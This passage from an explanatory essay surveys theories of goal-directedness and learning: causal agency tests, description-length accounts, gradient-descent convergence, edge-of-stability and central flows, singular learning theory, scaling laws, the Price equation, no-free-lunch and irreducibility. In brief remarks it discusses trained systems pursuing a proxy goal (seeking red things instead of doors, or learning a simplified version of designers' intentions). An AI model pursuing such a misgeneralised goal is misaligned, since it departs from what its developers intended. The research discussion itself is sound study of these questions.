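Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. It chooses to go left or right, but slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the ice will now choose left.

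A second experiment distinguishes what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The earlier theorem shows that behaviour in one fixed environment may not reveal this difference, so it helps to be able to intervene.

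Under this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn from rewards. The training process would produce different behaviour in a different environment, but the trained system usually can't adapt once its learning has stopped. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a participant pointed out that gradient descent would then be an agent. A respondent agreed, but said this was far from the ordinary meaning of the word.

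Kenton and colleagues also think that their test identifies which part of an optimising system is the agent, a question Flint left open. They doubt that retargetability can do this, because changing almost any part of a system changes its results. However, the proof that their test identifies agents correctly assumes that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes, and real animals do not.

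### Pursuing a goal as shortening a description

Assuming that a system has a goal can shorten a description of what the system does. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) proves a separate result about descriptions of the world. Any agent that maximises expected utility also makes the world easier to describe in a code suited to the agent's goal.

An efficient code uses short descriptions for outcomes it treats as probable. An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. To turn a utility function u into a code, give each outcome x the probability

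P(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of 2^u over all the outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number of bits needed to describe x is then

−log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Averaging over whatever outcomes an action might lead to gives

expected description length = log₂ Z − expected utility

Z depends on the utility function but not on the action, so the action with the highest expected utility always gives the world the shortest expected description. If a builder wants a house, the code gives short descriptions to worlds with a house and long ones to worlds with a pile of timber, so building the house shortens the description. In a review of the essay, Leon Lang compares this to machine learning in reverse, because Wentworth's agent changes the world to fit a model, while researchers usually change the model.

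The number of bits depends on the arbitrary scale chosen for the utilities, so bits are a less natural unit for optimisation than they might seem. The table shows the description lengths for three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and for the same outcomes with every utility doubled.

| Utility | Bits | Doubled utility | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.64 | 0 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 6 | 2.33 |
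| 4 | 0.64 | 8 | 0.33 |

Doubling the utilities never changes which action an agent prefers, but it means that moving from the worst outcome to the best saves 8 bits instead of 4. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects these bits as a measure of optimisation for this reason.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that a goal need not narrow the world down by much. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits, compared with 100 for any state. The difference is this small however much depends on avoiding the hated states. Wentworth's equation still holds, but it doesn't support the picture of optimisation as squeezing the world into a small target set.

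The equation also works for every utility function on a finite set of outcomes, so it can't help an observer decide which goal a system has, or whether assuming a goal is worthwhile.

### Whether every behaviour maximises something

For any behaviour, someone can define a utility function that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. A table, for example, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to standing still. If such functions count, everything has a goal, and the fourth account can't distinguish optimisers from other systems.

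The usual reply is to penalise complicated goals, as Yudkowsky did when he required a goal to save more bits than it takes to state. The goal of "making exactly these ten steps" predicts the animal's steps with certainty but takes 10 bits to state, so it scores 1/1,024, the same as the coin. The goal of reaching food scores higher, at 0.039 ÷ 32, or 0.0012. Its lead grows as the animal takes more steps, because the invented goal has to list each new step.

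This reply works well when the observer has a fixed list of simple goals and devices. It has a problem when the observer considers every possible computer program and penalises only length. As Orseau and colleagues point out, one possible device is a general planning program with a goal written into it. Describing any agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner to the description. Conversely, a short program can turn any device into an agent whose goal is to do what that device would do. Neither kind of description can therefore beat the other by more than a fixed number of bits, however long the observer watches.

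Penalising computing time as well as length would help, since planning takes a lot of computation. But Orseau and colleagues don't count the computation their agents use for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. This could restore the balance, but they don't justify doubling in particular, and whether a borderline system counts as an agent would depend on that choice.

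MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by letting goals refer only to effects on the world, such as where the cheese ends up, so that a system can fail to have a goal. If goals could also refer to a system's own actions, any system that never acts at random would get the maximum score for some goal. For this reason, they think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The restriction is easier to defend than a doubled penalty, but somebody still has to choose which effects to include, and a system that pursues an effect nobody thought to measure may get a low score.

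### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability because it depends on what the observer knew and considered beforehand. Some of this dependence fades with observation, so two observers who initially disagree by 5 bits about how plausible a goal is will soon agree if they keep watching the same animal.

Other differences between observers persist even when both have seen the same evidence. In one of the grid experiments, the triangle heads for one balloon, then changes course and goes to another. For an observer who considers only agents that never change goals, the path favours a device by about a trillion to one. For an observer who also considers agents that occasionally change goals, it favours an agent by about 700 trillion to one. Watching the whole path again would not help the first observer, but considering more hypotheses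 could lead them to the second's conclusion, so this disagreement is more like a correctable mistake than a matter of taste.

The causal test depends less on the observer, because whether a rock would change size doesn't depend on who describes it. But the observer still has to choose where the system ends, as the thermostat shows, and how much detail to include. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with two parts, a critic that predicts rewards and an actor that chooses actions based on those predictions. A detailed description contains two agents with different goals, and a coarser one contains a single agent whose goal is reward. They accept both descriptions as accurate.

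Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system. Their first examples are not very convincing. They argue that a mouse wandering through a maze with no cheese would count as seeking cheese, because no path is better than any other for getting it. But MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every path in that maze zero, the lowest possible score, because assuming the goal does not improve predictions.

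Their argument about how precisely to state a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player who wins might have wanted to win by a certain margin. If two goals lead to the same actions in every situation an observer has seen, no score based on those actions can separate them. An experimenter can rule out some possibilities by replacing the cheese with cream cheese, but there will always be finer distinctions to test.

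They also point out that most of these methods assume a single agent in a passive environment. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside a system does not necessarily settle what its goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals leave no readable trace, because the networks only sorted points into categories and the classifiers were given only raw weights. Bush and colleagues had more success reading plans from activations in a Sokoban network, although a plan to push a box is not the same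 as a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose placing systems in realistic simulations with other agents and recording patterns such as persistence, without first deciding what the goals are. They accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's essay for people working on AI safety, similarly recommends that they stop debating whether future systems will "be agents".

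In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a system fails to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate these causes in language models. The method estimates a model's abilities in controlled tasks, then works out the best the model could do on a larger task with those abilities. Comparing the model's actual performance with this standard, instead of with perfection, indicates how readily it uses its abilities.

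A goal that predicts behaviour very well may do so only in familiar conditions. Hubinger and colleagues' maze program would get the same score for seeking doors as for seeking red things, as long as every door was red. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a system's true goals may be the ones that keep predicting its behaviour when conditions change. To predict where the program will go in a maze with a blue door, an observer must therefore have watched it in mazes where doors and red things were in different places, or know how it chooses its route.

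## The case that learning follows simple laws

We can predict what a system will do by watching it in many different conditions, or by finding laws that hold for every system that learns in the same way. A gas has far too many molecules for anyone to follow, yet its pressure depends on little more than its temperature and density. Some researchers expect that a few quantities similarly determine how a training run proceeds, even though it may adjust billions of numbers. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the search for such quantities as an open problem. Researchers already have several candidates to start from.

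### How fast gradient descent must improve

The most secure laws concern gradient descent. They require the objective to be *smooth*, meaning that the gradient never changes by more than C times the distance moved, for some fixed number C. A step size of 1/C then always lowers the objective, unless the gradient is already zero. The number of steps needed depends on what else we can assume about the objective.

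| Objective | Steps needed | What they achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and convex | D²C/ε | Value within ε of the lowest |
| Smooth and strongly convex | (C/μ) ln(D²/ε) | Squared distance from the minimum of at most ε |
| Smooth, not convex | 2Cδ/ε² | A gradient no longer than ε at some step |

D is the distance from the starting point to a minimum, and δ is how far the objective's starting value is above its lowest value (or above any lower bound on it). The two convex formulas, without constant factors, come from Garrigos and Gower (2023), *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*.

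An objective is *strongly convex* if it curves upwards in every direction at least as much as the parabola μx²/2. It has exactly one minimum, so we know where the search will end and roughly how long it will take. If C is 100, μ and D are both 1, and ε is one millionth, gradient descent needs about 1,400 steps. With convexity alone, the formula gives 100 million steps, although ε then limits the error in the objective's value instead of the squared distance. These formulas are good examples of simple laws because they give the same guarantee for any two objectives with the same C, μ and D, however much the objectives differ otherwise.

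The non-convex case, which Weissmann treats in a separate section, has a short proof. With a step size of 1/C, a step from a point where the gradient has length g lowers the objective by at least g²/(2C). If the gradient's length stayed above ε for T steps, the objective would fall by more than Tε²/(2C). It can't fall by more than δ, so T must be less than 2Cδ/ε².

This guarantees only a small gradient. A run of the square-root program that starts at 0 meets the guarantee before it takes a step, although the objective is higher at 0 than anywhere else between the two roots. The formula doesn't distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Reaching a true local minimum can take much more computation than reaching a small gradient.

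Some non-convex objectives have a stronger guarantee. The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition* requires the objective's height above its lowest value to be at most g²/2μ, where g is the size of the gradient and μ is a positive constant. A point can therefore have a small gradient only if its value is nearly the lowest possible. Garrigos and Gower's example is t² + 3 sin² t, which is not convex but has no local minima above its lowest value. Under this condition, gradient descent approaches the lowest value about as fast as it does on a strongly convex objective. Garrigos and Gower add that the training losses of wide enough neural networks meet the condition within bounded regions. But an objective that meets it can have many minima, such as every point on a curve, so we can predict how low the search will get but not which solution it will find.

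All these results depend on assumptions about the objective, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that some such assumption is unavoidable. The important question is therefore whether real training meets these assumptions.

### The edge of stability

Neural networks usually break the assumption, made in standard proofs, that the *sharpness* of the loss stays below 2/η, where η is the step size. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured it during training in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. The proofs make this assumption because, if the sharpness S were constant, each step would multiply the error in that direction by 1 − ηS. Once S passed 2/η, this factor would be below −1, so the error would change sign and grow at every step.

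In the experiments, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss began to rise and fall from step to step but still decreased over longer periods. The same pattern appeared in a range of image classifiers and in a transformer trained on text.

Training would be extremely slow with a step size small enough to satisfy the classical theory. In one image classifier trained with almost infinitely small steps, sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the threshold throughout would require a step size of less than 0.0009 and at least 16,622 training steps. Training with a step size of 0.16 took 329 steps.

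These findings undermine the old guarantees but also reveal a new regularity. The step size, a single number chosen by the experimenter, determines where the sharpness settles in a network with a very large number of weights. In one run, the researchers let the sharpness settle at 200, then cut the step size to raise the threshold to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold.

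The rule can fail in very wide networks and on easy tasks, where the sharpness rises less and may never reach the threshold. With cross-entropy, a common loss function, the sharpness often drops near the end of training. Most importantly, the rule holds only for *full-batch* training, in which every step uses all the training data. Developers nearly always use stochastic gradient descent instead, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch. Larger steps still lead to lower sharpness with this method, but it doesn't settle at a value that anyone can calculate from the step size.

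In the square-root program, the sharpness at √2 is 16, so the estimate can settle there only if the step size is below 2/16, or 0.125. With a step size of 0.13 and a starting estimate of 1, the program ends up alternating forever between about 1.255 and 1.532. The average of these is 1.394, slightly below √2, and the sharpness at that average is 15.3, just below the threshold of 15.4 for this step size.

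Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why the swings don't grow without limit. The loss is more sharply curved on one side of the average position than on the other, so the gradient pushes back harder from that side and the average position drifts towards the flatter side. Larger swings make this drift stronger. Once the sharpness falls below the threshold, the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that behaves like this and rigorously analyses why training on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η.

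Mathematicians call an abrupt change in behaviour, like the one at a step size of 0.125, a bifurcation. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) attempts to build a theory of the subject on such changes. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness of neural networks tends to rise.

### An equation for the average path

The individual swings are hard to analyse, particularly when a network swings in several directions at once. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore looked for an equation for the path with the swings averaged out.

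Suppose the weights are a distance x from their average position, in the sharpest direction. The gradient there is approximately the sum of three parts:

- the gradient at the average position;
- a push back towards the average, proportional to x;
- ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness.

Over many swings, x averages to zero, so the push back and forth cancels out. But x² is never negative, so the part that depends on it remains. If σ² is the average of x², the average position w moves according to

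rate of change of w = −η × (gradient of loss + ½σ² × gradient of sharpness)

Gradient descent therefore behaves as though its objective included a penalty for sharpness. The researchers found σ² from the fact that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, since only one value of σ² keeps it there. Below that threshold there are no lasting swings, so σ² is zero. The researchers call the resulting smooth path a *central flow*, and they extended the method to any number of unstable directions.

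We can test the equation on the square-root program with a step size of 0.13. The flow starts at 1 and climbs to 1.396, where the sharpness reaches the threshold. The slope of the loss there is −0.286 and the slope of the sharpness is 33.5. To cancel the pull of the loss, σ² must be 2 × 0.286 ÷ 33.5, or 0.017, so the equation predicts swings of 0.131 to either side. The program actually swings by 0.139 around 1.394, so the prediction is close but not exact.

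Cohen and colleagues tested their flows on six kinds of neural network. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer classified small photographs, while an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model learned to sort sequences. Each network started from the same weights as its flow, and the researchers measured how far the two moved apart. This distance generally stayed small, and was much smaller than the network's distance from *gradient flow*, the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. The central flows also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings in each unstable direction. Similar flows also worked for RMSProp, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, though somewhat less accurately.

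The predictions got worse as the step size increased. In one convolutional network, the flow still matched the loss curve at larger step sizes, but its outputs for a test image visibly differed from the network's. Sudden spikes in training could also make a network deviate from the predicted path, as could components with sharp corners, such as the widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Errors were more common with cross-entropy loss than with squared error.

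The averaging argument is not a rigorous proof, so it relies on these experiments for support, and they are impressive. The equation was not fitted to the paths it predicted, and a wrong equation would probably have drifted away from them over thousands of steps. However, the method doesn't yet cover momentum or the random batches used in ordinary training. Following a central flow also requires repeatedly calculating the sharpness and how it changes, which takes so much computation that the researchers could test only small networks. Training a network directly takes less computation than using a central flow to predict where training will end.

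A central flow also treats the loss as a black box. It can show that a larger step size will keep a network in flatter regions, but not what the network will learn there.

### When a simpler solution is more probable

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, connects the shape of the loss with the kind of solution learning favours. It mostly concerns *Bayesian inference*. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights, then raises the probability of settings that fit the data well and lowers the rest, rather than following a path from one setting to another.

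The total weight of a region of settings after n samples depends on how well its settings fit and how many of them there are. The *free energy* of the region is minus the natural logarithm of that weight, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give Watanabe's approximation for a region around a local minimum:

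free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

L is the average loss per sample at the minimum, and λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures the solution's complexity.

A model with a single weight w illustrates where λ comes from. After n samples, the settings of w that still have substantial probability are those whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. If the loss rises as w², these settings extend about 1/√n on either side of the minimum. If it rises as w⁴, they extend about n^(−1/4), which for 10,000 samples is 0.1 instead of 0.01. In general, the volume of good settings shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ ln n. So λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A solution with a low λ has a broad basin that keeps more of its volume as the data accumulate.

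Suppose one region contains a simple solution with λ = 5 and another contains an accurate solution with λ = 20. The simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher per sample. Measuring loss relative to the accurate solution gives the following free energies.

| Samples | Simple solution | Accurate solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.5 | 138.2 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 146.1 | 184.2 | Simple |
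| 14,358 | 191.4 | 191.4 | Neither |
| 20,000 | 249.5 | 198.1 | Accurate |

The simple solution is more probable as long as 0.01n is less than 15 ln n, which is true until about 14,400 samples. The penalty for its errors grows in proportion to n, while the advantage of its simplicity grows only with the logarithm of n, so the accurate solution eventually becomes more probable. The odds shift quite suddenly, from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it over about 1,000 samples. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, and if these differed by 5 nats between the regions, the crossing would move by about 560 samples.

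This is close to what believers in simple laws hope for, because two numbers summarise everything that matters about each region. Surprisingly, it also predicts that a learner may settle on a worse solution even though the data favour a better one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that this could lead an AI system to learn a simplified version of its designers' intentions, even if the training data specify those intentions perfectly.

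But networks learn by gradient training, not by Bayesian inference. Training follows one path from one starting point and can miss a region that has nearly all the probability. The n in the formula counts samples, whereas training proceeds in steps and may use the same samples many times. Applying the formula to training means assuming that more steps have a similar effect to more data.

Carroll and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this when they trained transformers on a regression task that had both a generalising and a memorising solution. The networks first approached the generalising solution, which had the lower estimated λ, then moved to the memorising one. The theory would suggest this order, but the result doesn't show that the formula can predict *when* a network will switch. To make that prediction, researchers would need to know which regions exist and estimate L and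 λ for each before training reached them.

### Predicting loss from scale

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss from little information. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, documented precise relationships between the loss, the model's size and the amount of computation used in training. These relationships are power laws, so multiplying the computation by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss, or the part of it that training can remove, by another fixed factor. If the exponent were −0.05, for example, ten times as much computation would reduce that loss by about 11%, whether the model was small or large.

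This is the most useful kind of simple law for a developer, who can measure a few small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. But the laws are observed regularities, and AISI points out that they lack a mechanistic explanation. Some researchers link the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data vary, and others to how common different patterns are in the data. Until someone settles this, it will be hard to know which changes to the data or training method would make an existing trend unreliable.

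Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, which can hide large changes in particular abilities. A language model's loss on a word is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. Suppose one word in 10,000 of a test text is the answer to a sum. If the model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 99%, it goes from failing at arithmetic to almost always succeeding, but its average loss falls by only ln 99 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0005 nats.

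Steady progress can also produce an apparently sudden ability. If a task takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right, improving its accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate from 11% to 60%, assuming the errors are independent. A forecaster could predict this jump from the accuracy per step and the number of steps, but the average loss alone doesn't provide either number.

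Two models can have the same loss on every kind of training example but use different methods, and so may behave differently on new inputs. The maze program, for example, could have learned to seek either doors or red things. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development to industrial chemistry, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. Scaling laws give AI developers similar control over the loss, but not over the exact abilities and properties of the finished system. AISI also notes that training runs with the same architecture can end in qualitatively different solutions, with some models memorising and others generalising. Developers can therefore use a scaling law to estimate reliably how well a model will predict text on average, but not what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

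### One equation for learning and natural selection

The widest claim to a simple law comes from the biologist Steven Frank. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that natural selection, Bayesian inference and most methods for training neural networks share a single mathematical form. He starts from the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to divide a change in a population's average trait into two parts:

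change in average = covariance of fitness and trait + average change from parent to offspring

Fitness here is relative, so its average is 1, and the second average gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

Suppose half the finches on an island have beaks 10 mm long and the other half have beaks 12 mm long. The short-beaked birds have a relative fitness of 0.5 and the long-beaked birds 1.5. The covariance between relative fitness and beak length is 0.5 mm. If every chick's beak ends up 0.1 mm shorter than its parent's, the average rises by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 mm, from 11 mm to 11.4 mm.

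Frank rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness against the trait. In the example, the variance is 1 and fitness rises by 0.5 for each extra millimetre, which again gives 0.5. With several traits or parameters, and with random noise added, the equation becomes

change = M × f + b + noise

The force f is the direction and strength of the push towards better performance. The metric M determines how far the system moves in response, and the bias b covers changes that don't come directly from that push. These terms take different forms in different processes.

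| Process | M | f | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of traits | Slope of fitness | Change from parent to offspring |
| Gradient descent | Step size | Downhill slope of loss | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Downhill slope of loss | None |
| Adam | Scaling for each parameter | Downhill slope of loss | Momentum |

Newton's method takes longer steps where the loss curves less. Adam, a common method for training neural networks, estimates a suitable step size from past gradients and uses momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next.

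Natural selection and Newton's method share a mathematical form. A population with little variation in a trait responds weakly to selection on it, just as Newton's method moves only a little in a direction where the loss curves sharply. Frank explains that this form recurs because M × f is the best step for a system that gains from improving its performance but incurs a penalty that rises with the square of the distance it moves. M is larger in directions where the penalty is smaller.

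The equation can't be used to predict anything, though, until someone supplies its terms. Frank writes that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and that, as derived, it is "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". If the short-beaked finches had died in a chance lightning strike, the average beak length would have changed by the same amount, and the equation would have fit just as well. Biologists would expect further change in the next generation only if long beaks had helped the birds to survive.

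Even then, they would need to know whether the long-beaked birds' threefold advantage in offspring would continue. If it did, selection would add 0.3 mm in the next generation instead of 0.5 mm, because three quarters of the birds would already have long beaks. The Price equation is consistent with both figures. The 0.3 mm prediction depends on assuming that the advantage continues, which is a claim about finches and their island that could be false.

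A central flow, by contrast, specifies how the force and the swings depend on the current weights, so a network could depart from the predicted path, and with large steps some networks do. Frank's equation can't fail in this way because it holds for any change. It can help researchers recognise when two fields have found the same method, but it gives them no reason to expect that evolution and gradient descent will reach similar results.

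## The case that no simple general description exists

Frank's equation covers every process of change only because researchers have to supply new terms for each one. Sceptics expect any general account of search or learning to have the same weakness. Some point out that no search method beats another across all possible problems. Others point out that the only way to find out what certain processes will do is to run them. A more recent argument is that large language models may not be optimisers at all.

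### Averaging over every possible problem

David Wolpert and William Macready compared search methods on all possible problems at once in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They assumed a finite number of points to search, each with one of a finite number of values. An objective f assigns a value to every point. Their theorem states that for any two search methods a and b that never query the same point twice, and any number of queries m,

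sum over all f of P(values seen | f, m, a) = sum over all f of P(values seen | f, m, b)

Therefore, if every objective has equal weight, any score that depends only on the values seen has the same average for both methods. The theorem counts queries but not the computation needed to choose them.

Suppose three points, A, B and C, each have a value of 0 or 1. This gives eight possible objectives, each written in the table as its values at A, B and C in that order. The aim is to find a point with the value 1.

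| First 1 found on | Searching A, B, C | Searching C, A, B | Number of objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 4 |
| Second query | 010, 011 | 100, 110 | 2 |
| Third query | 001 | 010 | 1 |
| Never | 000 | 000 | 1 |

The two searches succeed quickly on different objectives, but the totals are the same. Choosing the next point based on earlier values doesn't help either. After a 0 at A, four objectives remain. Two of them have a 1 at B, and two have a 1 at C. On larger problems, a method that moves towards higher values does no better on average than one that moves towards lower values.

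The tie can disappear if some objectives can't occur. Suppose the values never fall from A to C, which leaves 000, 001, 011 and 111. A search that starts at C finds a 1 immediately in three of the four cases, while one that starts at A does so in one. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that the tie holds only for sets of objectives that include every rearrangement of each member's values. This set includes 001 but not its rearrangement 010.

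Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. They discuss a related theorem about learning from labelled examples. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 photographs as "cat" or "not cat", but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 2¹⁰⁰ can be described that briefly. Labellings that people care about usually belong to this minority because they follow patterns. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could also learn from tables of data unrelated to images, and that language models favoured simple sequences even before training. They conclude that one learner with a general preference for simplicity can work in many fields.

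A simple objective can be hard to search. A lock that opens for one code in a million can be described briefly, with the rule and about 20 bits for the code. If every code is equally likely, trying them in any order takes about 500,000 attempts on average. A useful theory therefore has to describe the features of a problem that a particular search can exploit. The guarantees for gradient descent, for example, assume a smooth or strongly convex objective. Wolpert and Macready's theorem rules out a law that favours one search method whatever the problem, but it allows short laws about how a particular search method performs on a particular class of problems.

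### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its state after many steps with much less work than running it. His standard examples are cellular automata in which each row of black and white cells determines the next.

In the automaton known as rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from one black cell, this draws Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black. A quick test shows whether an entry in Pascal's triangle is odd, so a computer can find the colour of a cell in row one million by comparing two binary numbers of about 20 digits. Rule 30 is nearly as simple. If a cell and its right neighbour were both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's previous colour, and otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. The centre column begins black, black,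 white, black, black, black, white, white. Nobody has found a shortcut for calculating its millionth cell, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a substantial one exists.

In 2024, Wolfram applied the idea to evolution and machine learning using models small enough to draw. In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, the genome is the rule of a cellular automaton, and the organism is the pattern that the rule grows from one cell. Fitness is the number of steps before the pattern dies out, and patterns that grow forever don't count. Each generation makes a random change to the rule and keeps it unless fitness falls. This process found long-lived patterns, with fitness typically staying flat for long periods and then jumping. Separate runs found different patterns, many so intricate that Wolfram could give no short explanation of why they died out when they did.

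*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* replaces a neural network with a grid in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. Training randomly changes which rule a cell follows and keeps the changes that don't make the results worse. These grids learned to compute simple functions, again in ways that were hard to explain. Wolfram compares training to building a wall from stones that happen to fit together, instead of from purpose-made bricks. He thinks that machine learning finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to work, and that we therefore shouldn't expect a general explanation of how trained systems work.

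In the models, a very simple search can find solutions that seem to have no simple explanation. This doesn't establish that training in general is irreducible. Wolfram infers irreducibility from how complicated the patterns look, and nobody has proved it even for rule 30. Training can also produce a compact algorithm, as it did in Saparov and colleagues' path-finding transformers.

Some evidence from real networks fits Wolfram's view. Central flows, for example, take more computation to follow than the training they describe, so a good explanation of a process doesn't necessarily let us predict it with less computation.

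An irreducible process can still have coarse features that are easy to predict. Rule 30's pattern is 2t + 1 cells wide after t steps. In Wolfram's model of evolution, fitness never falls, because selection discards any change that would lower it. Wolfram accepts this and calls such features "pockets of reducibility". Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for them systematically in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), by grouping cells into blocks and searching for a simpler rule that the blocks follow. They succeeded for most of the simplest automata, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation. Rule 30 was one of the few exceptions. We therefore can't tell from a process's irreducibility alone whether the feature we care about is predictable.

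### Language models as dynamical systems

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a model is a dynamical system that has to be trained to act as an optimiser. If that training only partly succeeds, we will not predict the model's failures well by assuming that it has a goal, even if we choose the wrong goal that best fits its behaviour.

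Dynamical systems and optimisers overlap, since gradient descent is both, as is any optimising system in Flint's sense. The disagreement is about how easily training can produce an optimiser. Hägele and colleagues point out that systems that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so a random choice would almost never find one. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) replies with a convincing argument, written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet training finds them because it doesn't choose at random.

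Hägele and colleagues have a better argument about how errors accumulate. If every step adds an independent random error with a variance of 1, the total variance after 100 steps is 100. In the square-root program, each step near the root leaves only 60% of the existing error, so with the same random errors added, the variance would level off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6²), or about 1.6, however long the program ran. A language model doing a long task needs a comparable way to correct itself, and it often can't undo actions that affect the outside world.

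### Splitting errors into bias and variance

To find out what language models' failures are like, Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error due to variance. It is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer, and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from scatter around an almost correct average.

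They calculated this in several ways and got similar results. One way was to write an answer as a list of probabilities and measure its squared distance from the correct list. The table shows this calculation for a question with four options, where A is correct.

| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
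| A and B equally often | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row has the highest score, even though it makes the same mistake every time it fails. The model in the second row guesses at random among the wrong answers and scores much lower. Hägele and colleagues divide by the total error so that they can compare models that fail at different rates, but the score still tends to rise as errors become rarer.

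The effect is even clearer in their software tests, which a model's code either passes or fails. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). For a single test, error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the pass rate. A model that gets better at the test therefore scores as more incoherent.

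The measure is more informative when comparing models with the same average success. A model that always passes one test and never passes another scores 0, whereas a model that passes each half the time scores 0.5.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

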